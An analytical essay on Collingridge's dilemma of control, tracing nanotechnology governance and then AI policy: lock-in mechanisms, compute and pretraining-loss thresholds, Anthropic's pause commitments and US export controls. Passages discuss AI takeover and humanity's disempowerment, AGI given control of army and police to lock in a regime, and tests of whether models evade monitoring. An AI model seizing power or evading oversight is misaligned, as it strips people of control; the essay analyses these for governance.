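London's planners can measure the sea for decades before they have to raise a wall, but a government may not know what to measure about a new technology until millions of people depend on it. David Collingridge made this problem famous as the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

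*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma arises because a technology's effects usually become evident only as people deploy it, expand its use and work it into the economy, which also makes it hard to change. People have the most influence over a technology at the start, just as early draws have the most influence in a Pólya urn.

### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge wanted governments and companies to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo.

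Suppose a new coating for food packaging has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 50, and a 20% chance of doing harm of 200 over the time people use it. The harm would become apparent after ten years, when the coating had done 20 of that harm. Replacing it would then cost 150, because every packaging plant would be using it. The government could spend 5 to keep an older coating in production, which would cut the cost of replacement to 20.

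| Policy | Result if safe | Result if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the coating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it for good | 50 | −200 | 0 |
| Allow it, and replace it if it proves harmful | 50 | −170 | 6 |
| Do the same, but keep the older coating in production | 45 | −45 | 27 |

A government that knew from the start whether the coating was safe could expect a gain of 40, only 13 more than under the correctable policy. But if the damage in the first ten years were 150 instead of 20, the expected gain from the correctable policy would fall to 1, so Collingridge's remedy works best against harm that builds up slowly.

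Like other kinds of flexible planning, this still takes some foresight. In the example, the government has to know that replacing the coating will be expensive unless somebody keeps making the old one.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Chemists can find some dangers in a laboratory before a product goes on sale, and governments can sometimes change an entrenched technology, as Britain did with its small coal wagons. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of Collingridge's work. On its own, the dilemma sounds like a reason to give up, but Collingridge meant it as a reason to choose technologies and policies that leave room for mistakes.

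Attempts to control a technology may still fail. Saner (2013) argues that if we are pessimistic about foresight, we should expect that societies may have to adapt to some technologies on a large scale. He criticises governments for relying on control alone when a technology develops quickly or spreads widely. For example, a government can make it easier for anyone who loses a job to retrain, even if it can't tell which jobs a new machine will replace.

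### Would the technology arrive anyway?

If a technology is bound to arrive, acting early to prevent it looks pointless. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture seems to support this view. He claims that if research continues, it will eventually yield every important basic capability that is possible. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the first piles form, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. If researchers neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or their tools may improve until even a tiny effort is enough.

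Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever achieves it. Or it might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, perhaps because of a permanent worldwide ban, even though other research continues. The conjecture does not cover a world where research stops, perhaps because a very stable government with great powers of surveillance prefers to keep things as they are.

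Simultaneous invention is common, which gives the conjecture some support, but the conjecture is very hard to test because it has no deadline. If nobody has built a possible machine after a thousand years, a believer can still say that someone will. So accepting the conjecture gives no reason to think that a particular technology will arrive within the period a government cares about.

If the conjecture is true, policy can still affect the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 30 years and a defence against it in 40, and that each year with the weapon but no defence carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe during the gap is

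1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%.

If extra funding brought the defence forward by five years, the chance would fall to about 10%, although both technologies would still arrive. Policy can also affect what people do with a capability once they have it. Several countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to.

### What people expected of nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler used the term "theoretical applied science" for the study of machines that nobody can build yet. His main subject was nanotechnology, the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). He described "assemblers", tiny machines that would bring molecules together exactly where engineers wanted them. Bostrom notes that this work has not produced agreement on whether such machines are feasible.

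Nanotechnology raised both high hopes and high fears in the early 2000s. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a widely read article that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could cause human extinction. Drexler worried even more that people would use advanced nanotechnology to control and oppress populations. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on producing nanomaterials until scientists understood the risks better. Supporters expected progress in stages, from tiny particles that improved existing products, such as tennis rackets and self-cleaning glass, to complex structures that engineers would assemble from the bottom up. In 1999 the American programme's planners forecast that nanotechnology would reach mass use by 2020.

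### The American plan

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated federal research since 2001. *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, by Roco, Harthorn and colleagues (2010), describes its first decade. Twenty-five agencies took part, and the initiative supported about 100 new research centres and networks. Its planners published ten-year visions and wrote a new strategic plan every three years. They also paid for research on the technology's effects on society from the beginning. In 2005 the National Science Foundation set up two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

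The political scientist David Guston, who led the Arizona centre, helped to develop anticipatory governance, an approach meant to build a society's capacity to manage a technology while that is still possible. People explore several plausible futures without trying to predict which will happen, members of the public discuss what they want from the technology, and social scientists work alongside the scientists in the laboratory. In Collingridge's terms, the approach tries to make better use of the early period, when the technology is easy to change. For example, a laboratory that could use either of two particles might pick the one that is easier to filter out of waste water.

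*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) proposes testing such efforts by asking how well they would have worked in earlier technological revolutions. Gutenberg's press helped bring about the Reformation and mass literacy, and a few centuries later an improved version printed *Mein Kampf*. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, the United States founded a military research agency whose communications network later became the Internet. It is hard to imagine a panel of experts foreseeing either chain of events. The essay suggests that such comparisons might make us more modest about prediction and more interested in the institutions that gather information and make decisions.

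### Did the planning work?

By the mid-2020s nobody had built Drexler's assemblers, but less dramatic kinds of nanotechnology were common. For example, the fatty particles that carry mRNA in Covid vaccines are roughly 100 nanometres across. The forecast of mass use by 2020 came true, though it was almost certain to, because a definition based on size covers products as different as sunscreen and computer chips.

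The planners seem to have spent little effort on governing machines that were never built. Roco and colleagues report that extreme predictions had receded by 2010, and that governance had mostly dealt with simple nanomaterials. But it had not controlled even these firmly. Officials in the United States and Britain had asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they used, with limited impact. New products were moving ahead of regulation, partly because regulators were waiting for agreed names and methods of measurement, which is a small example of the dilemma of control.

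In the meantime, governments relied partly on codes of conduct, standards bodies and public discussions. Surber (2025) points out in *Too Enabling to Fail* that such measures have no legal force. Some places later adopted firmer rules. Since 2020, for example, EU chemicals law has required companies to supply specific information about the nanoscale forms of their substances.

Nanotechnology has not caused a catastrophe, but this is very weak evidence that the planning worked. Suppose effective planning would have cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The chance of avoiding one would then be 95% if the planning worked and 90% if it did nothing, a ratio of only 1.06.

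There is better evidence that the programme produced expertise. Very few social scientists were studying nanotechnology in 2000. By 2010 nearly half of all articles on its social aspects had at least one American author, compared with about a quarter of all nanotechnology articles from 2005 to 2007. The money clearly paid for research, but these figures do not measure whether the research changed what laboratories or companies did. Roco and Guston were also assessing programmes they had helped to build.

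On this evidence, the planning probably built some useful capacity, mainly for testing and discussing materials, but gave governments little control. Nobody knows how well this capacity would have worked in an emergency. Comparing laboratories that worked with social scientists with similar ones that did not would show more about whether the planning was worth the money.

### Groves on contingency and risk

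Christopher Groves, a social scientist at Cardiff University, thinks the debate about nanotechnology went wrong by treating uncertainty as risk. In *Nanotechnology, Contingency and Finitude*, he uses "contingency" to mean all the ways the future is uncertain, not only sensitivity to small causes.

Groves distinguishes four kinds of contingency in researchers' own work. With risk, they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. With uncertainty, they understand the system but not the probabilities. With ignorance, they don't understand the system well enough, and with what he calls nescience, they are unaware of a possibility until it surprises them. Other kinds are social, such as disagreement about which experts to trust, which values matter and how broadly to define a problem. For example, a council that has to dispose of toxic waste needs different evidence depending on whether it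 asks how to make one dump safe, how industry could produce less waste, or whether people should consume less.

He illustrates the problem with a case that the sociologist Brian Wynne studied. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium persisted in sheep on the Cumbrian hills in England, contrary to scientists' predictions. The predictions relied on measurements from the 1960s that were unsuited to the purpose. Researchers then were concerned with the radiation dose to a person standing on contaminated ground, and had not studied how caesium moves through soil into grass, sheep and people.

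Groves traces such surprises to human finitude. People act under conditions they did not choose and cannot fully examine, and their actions have effects beyond what they know. Research can study only some things, leaving out others, and the technologies it leads to can interact with the world in new ways. He concludes that it is a mistake to put off action until more research has removed the uncertainty.

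This is a convincing argument against waiting for complete knowledge, but it does not show that risk research is a poor guide in general. The scientists in Cumbria found their mistake by taking new measurements. Groves gives governments no rule for deciding when to act, but he does identify some questions they can ask early, such as who is paying for the research and who will own the results. A government can find out the answers even if it has no idea what a new material will do to people's lungs in thirty years.

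The dilemma of control is less severe when people can foresee lock-in, even if they can't foresee how anyone will use the technology. Groves reports, for example, that researchers were patenting some of the basic components of nanotechnology at an early stage, which threatened to restrict later research. A government could have attached conditions to its grants, such as cheap licences for other researchers, without predicting any products.

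### Perez's technological surges

Even if nobody can foresee the effects of a particular technology, economies may absorb new technologies in a recurring pattern. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, identifies five technological revolutions since the 18th century and dates each from a single breakthrough.

| Start | Breakthrough | What spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|
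| 1771 | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens in Cromford, England | Factories, mechanised cotton production and canals |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* steam locomotive is tested | Steam power and railways |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering |
| 1908 | The first Model T Ford leaves the factory | Oil, cars and mass production |
| 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor | Computers and telecommunications |

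Each technological revolution has a cheap input, such as coal or microchips, and usually a new infrastructure. It also brings a new understanding of how best to organise work, which Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm. Companies adopt it under pressure from competitors, while public institutions typically lag twenty or thirty years behind.

In Scherrer's model (*Surges of Development and Techno-Economic Paradigms*, 2011), investors put more and more money into the new industries for the first twenty or thirty years, until a financial bubble bursts. Governments then have to adapt their rules and institutions to the technology. If they do this well, the technology's benefits spread through the economy for another twenty or thirty years, before it matures and productivity stops rising.

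Perez accepts that innovation is path-dependent, and her theory does not predict which technology will come next. She claims that the same sequence will follow whichever one does. If she is right, governments can use that sequence to help decide when to act, even though the technology itself is contingent. They have an especially good opportunity to influence who benefits in the years after the crash that forms part of the sequence. Scherrer therefore says the model is not deterministic, while Wolfgang Drechsler, who uses it to think about nanotechnology, calls it a mild form of technological determinism.

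The evidence for a regular pattern is thin. The gaps between the five starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. If the next gap falls within the same range, the next revolution will begin between 2004 and 2034, which is too imprecise to help a planner much. Perez also chose the dates after seeing what followed, and she allows for many exceptions.

Earlier long-wave theorists, such as Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter, tried to explain long-term rises and falls in economic growth. Perez instead tries to explain how technologies spread and transform society, so growth statistics are a less direct test of her theory. Drechsler concedes that long-wave theories are controversial and that some schools of economics regard them as unverifiable. In Scherrer's account, the economist Jan Kregel puts more weight on financial innovation, such as new ways for banks to package and sell loans. If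 Kregel is right, a government that watched only the new technology could miss the cause of the next crash.

### Investing in an uncertain future

Drechsler (2009), in *Governance in and of Techno-Economic Paradigm Shifts*, proposed that nanotechnology would very likely lead the sixth surge. In a later essay, *Nanotechnology, Governance and Public Management* (2011), he expected the next leading technology to break through between about 2025 and 2035. He acknowledged that nobody can be sure in advance which technology will lead. In the 1960s and 1970s, people expected nuclear power to lead, not computers.

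Early in the period he named, artificial intelligence looks like a stronger candidate than nanotechnology. But one could also describe AI as a late stage of the computer revolution, and Perez's theory seems to fit either description, which makes it harder to test.

Drechsler thinks governments don't need to work out now how they would govern a society built around nanotechnology, because such a society is too distant for any precautions to be necessary or possible. But he wants them to invest in the technology now. He thinks they should pay for basic research and for products that sound illusory, and leave areas such as paint and medicine to private companies. He does not discuss whether large outcomes depend on small causes.

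Drechsler says this requires a long-term strategy, competent officials and permission to make big mistakes. He argues that governments would not need to be involved if they supported only safe projects. His advice does not depend entirely on his forecast, since he tells governments to keep other technologies in mind and thinks biotechnology would need the same kind of state.

Allowing big mistakes is in tension with Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes cheap. The two are easiest to reconcile in basic research, where a government can stop funding a project that leads nowhere. A large new industry is much harder to abandon because workers, investors and whole towns come to depend on it, and they will press the government to keep paying even after the investment has failed.

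## How does the problem bear on planning for advanced AI?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that choices about advanced AI might still matter in a million years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that events fairly likely to happen in our lifetimes could have predictable effects for as long as civilisation lasts. Hardly anyone expects today's industrial policy to matter for that long, though public money can keep a failed industry going for decades.

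He is answering people who think that the effects of our actions eventually "wash out", except for human extinction. To prove them wrong, he needs effects that could easily not have happened and that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. We must also be able to say in advance whether they make that future better or worse, which we can't do for a butterfly's wingbeat.

MacAskill borrows a looser definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of society is locked in once its long-run future is much less uncertain. For example, a law is locked in if rulers could easily change it but almost certainly never will.

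### How early choices about AI might last

Four of MacAskill's mechanisms would give people more control over what comes after them. The first uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to enforce it, give the AGI control of the army and police, and store copies in several places. It could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

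The second mechanism is immortality. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values can last, but a digital mind doesn't age. If Stalin had been able to train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself.

People may be able to design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and whoever builds them will choose their preferences. A dictator who had designed his citizens to agree with him would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, a generation that designed the next one could make its moral mistakes permanent.

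Finally, people may learn to modify themselves. A religious zealot could make his own faith immune to evidence, and his later self would not want to undo the change.

The other three mechanisms would remove things that have upset such plans in the past. If people eventually discover every important technology, no new invention can overthrow the existing order. If power is concentrated in one country or group, no outside rival can do so either. If territory becomes much easier to defend than to attack, even a world with many powers could keep the same borders indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this might apply to other star systems, in which case whoever settles them first could keep them.

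None of these technologies has to exist at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is

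0.9^10 ≈ 35%,

and its chance of surviving forever is zero. But if the risk halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

### Would the effects fade, or would competition produce them anyway?

History gives reason to doubt this, because societies have changed constantly and very few early choices have clearly lasted. If a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that change is slowing down. To argue that, he relies on technologies that nobody has yet used to slow it.

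A different objection is that competition may produce the same result whatever anyone chooses. Suppose two countries begin with different rules for military AI, but each drops any rule that slows it down. Whichever country wins will then lock in much the same permissive system. The outcome would be permanent but hardly contingent, since it would depend little on the rules either country started with.

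MacAskill answers that competition may end, either because one side wins or because attack becomes too expensive. But this only partly answers the objection, since competition could shape the winner's values before it ends. If so, a treaty that changes how countries compete would do more good than a better rule in one country.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because we may be clueless about which lasting effects are good. MacAskill points out that people who worry about an AI takeover already make such judgments. If AI systems killed or disempowered humanity, they would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the takeover would be bad in the long run only if that civilisation were worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to think that we can judge this but can't judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

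He makes a similar point about extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that another species on Earth would build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. The chance that our part of space would stay empty is then less than about 25%. So if these other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

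A sceptic could accept both arguments and conclude that we can't judge any of these outcomes. The better reply is to find particular actions that we can argue would improve the outcome. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that his case depends on how convincing those actions are.

### The social singularity

MacAskill uses path dependence to argue that the future may soon become settled, while the philosopher Petr Jedlička uses it to argue that the next few years are more open than many forecasts suggest. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI as it takes over their work, culture and government. He focuses on two 2025 papers, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

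Jedlička complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. People who lose their jobs or their freedom may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Others will depend on AI companies for their living and defend them. Early decisions about training data, or about whether to let anyone download a model, may have lasting effects on later systems, and Europe, China and the United States are making different decisions. Jedlička therefore expects several branching paths rather than the single slide towards disempowerment that these scenarios describe.

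His "social singularity" is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the point at which AI begins to advance explosively. If enough people expect this explosive advance, they may act strongly enough to redirect AI development before the advance begins, or even to prevent it. A forecast of runaway AI could then turn out false because people believed it.

This is a useful warning against assuming the public will be passive, but it is weak evidence about what will happen. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He gives no probabilities, and accepts that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. If he is right, planning is also harder, because a government has to predict both the technology and how people will react to predictions about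 it.

### Regulating AI by training compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that people can make AI more or less risky by how they build and govern it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But Amodei, like anyone who makes policy, has to assume something like this. Governments have also had to make narrower assumptions, and events have already tested some of them.

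Some AI laws are based on the assumption that the amount of computation used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it might be. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers have to publish safety information about models above that threshold, and developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

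Compute was an attractive measure mainly because more of it had reliably produced better models for years. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. It is a single number, and small companies rarely use large amounts of it.

That pattern was already weakening when California passed its law. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its first stage of training than the model before it. Researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute, though many expected the growth in compute to resume.

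In December 2026 Anthropic gave a stronger reason for doubt. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

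The disclosure leaves open whether the California law covers some of the strongest models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, since a secret project might need less compute than the agreements assume. A commenter replied that "most" models might not include the largest ones, and that the most dangerous abilities may still require more than 10^26 operations.

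Both laws allow for revision. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests that the model is as capable as those above it. The Act's preamble says that the number should change as algorithms improve. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Europe's rule can therefore adapt faster, and its lower threshold left more room for error.

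Lowering a threshold buys only a limited amount of time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

Regulators would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years to keep covering the same abilities, and each cut would bring in more small developers.

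They may also not find out that the threshold needs to be lowered. Compute is only an indirect sign of danger, unlike the water level in London, and companies usually keep secret how much they use. If only developers above the threshold have to report, a regulator gets no information from the rule about capable models below it. In this case, the public learned about such models because a company chose to disclose the information.

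### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement calling the company unsafe later cited this decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

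Such a promise assumes that one company can stop without handing the lead to a less careful competitor. Amodei's more recent writing shows how far the company has moved from that assumption. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

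Some evidence suggests that rivals would slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to learn from. The article therefore argues that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead. But this is a better argument for a rule covering every American company than for a promise by one, since a company that stops alone can still lose to its American competitors.

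Anthropic later made smaller commitments. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. It asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the delay. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, which could partly answer this objection. Its policy has adapted, but Anthropic was also able to release itself from its original promise, and anyone who had planned on that promise would have been wrong within three years.

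### From a voluntary framework to export controls

The American government changed course much faster. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

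The order was based on the assumption that cooperation before release would be enough. The government then decided it needed to stop people from using models already available, and an old legal power let it act within days. It could reverse the decision 19 days later. This was possible because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. If people had downloaded the models, withdrawing them would have achieved much less.

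The policy was flexible, but the government had not said in advance what would make it change the policy. A developer reading the order in early June could not have predicted the withdrawal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. Developers who can't tell what would make the government block a model have little reason to prepare the right safeguards, just as a steel company may not invest if it can't predict a carbon tax.

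### Forecasts of progress and what happened

If compute is a poor guide, regulators might measure a model's progress more directly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, proposed using pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, known as pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the piece that came next),

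so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI's loss on its own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a loss they will not go below until they have better ways of understanding and monitoring their models.

Nobody would have predicted the recent fall in the loss of OpenAI's models from the earlier trend. The research group METR, which measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to these losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown, because in them each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of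 the loss that training can still remove. If that share is 10% and the removable loss is 0.5, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 and the next by 0.045.

OpenAI expects further powerful abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A government that needs 18 months to pass a law would have plenty of time at the old rate but would be far too late at the new one.

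It is unclear how long the new rate will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the drop may reflect two years of delayed research taking effect at once. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured it. If gw is right, extrapolating the new rate into 2027 could be as big a mistake as extrapolating the old rate into 2026 was.

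METR found a similar acceleration at Anthropic by other means. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of research with access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR thought AI's own help was the main reason. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

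Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasters projected. Both articles could be right, since models may improve quickly on tasks a computer can grade and slowly on messier ones. A regulator would then need to know which kind of task matters for the danger in question.

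### What should a rule measure?

Kaplan thinks a limit based on loss alone would be a mistake, because it would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for completing tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability score that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
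|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic adds that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train the next model.

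Testing finished models can also give imprecise results. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A rule for models that can complete 24-hour tasks might or might not have covered it.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. The limit would cover experiments as well as the final training run. Companies would be tempted to relabel their work as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases against the limit.

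Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. These measures are closer to what regulators worry about, but only the companies have the data.

### Early commitments or flexible rules?

The choice between acting early and waiting depends on whether a warning would arrive in time. Suppose there is a 2% chance that letting AI command a country's police would lead to a permanent loss of 1,000. A ban costs 10, so banning it now has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 − 10 = 10. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real and can ban the practice only if it is. But there is a probability m that it will then be too late. The expected value of waiting is

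0.02 × (1 − m) × (1,000 − 10) = 19.8(1 − m).

Waiting is better if m is below about 49%. If the chance of the loss is 10% instead of 2%, a ban now is worth 90 and waiting is worth 99(1 − m), so waiting is better only if m is below about 9%.

Early commitments therefore make most sense when the harm would be permanent, its probability isn't tiny, and the warning might come late. MacAskill gives reasons to think some harms from AI could be permanent, and the jump in OpenAI's progress shows how quickly the time to prepare can shrink. Powerful groups may also depend on the technology by the time its dangers are clear, as Collingridge's dilemma describes.

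Some early commitments also require very little forecasting. A country could ban giving an AI system permanent authority to enforce a law, or require such authority to expire unless a new parliament renews it. Legislators can see why the decision should stay open without knowing which model will come next or which values are best. Uncertainty about what is good in the long run strengthens the case for this, because it makes a permanent choice more dangerous. The main difficulty is that a less scrupulous rival may lock in its own values while others hold back, so the commitment needs to cover rivals too, and someone has to be able to check that they keep it.

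The first argument for flexible rules is that numerical thresholds have gone out of date quickly. About 15 months after California adopted one, a leading developer said that most of its new models fell below that threshold. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. If early choices about AI do last, early mistakes will last too. A permanent limit on models' loss, for example, could push the industry towards reinforcement learning before anyone knew whether that was safer.

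A law can be flexible without letting officials decide each case as they please. It can fix who measures progress, what access they have, how often the limits are reviewed and what happens when a developer crosses one, while leaving the numbers open to change. Kaplan favours combining tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. Using several measures gives regulators a chance to notice when one stops working. For example, anyone who compared the loss and test scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 could have seen that loss didn't capture something important.
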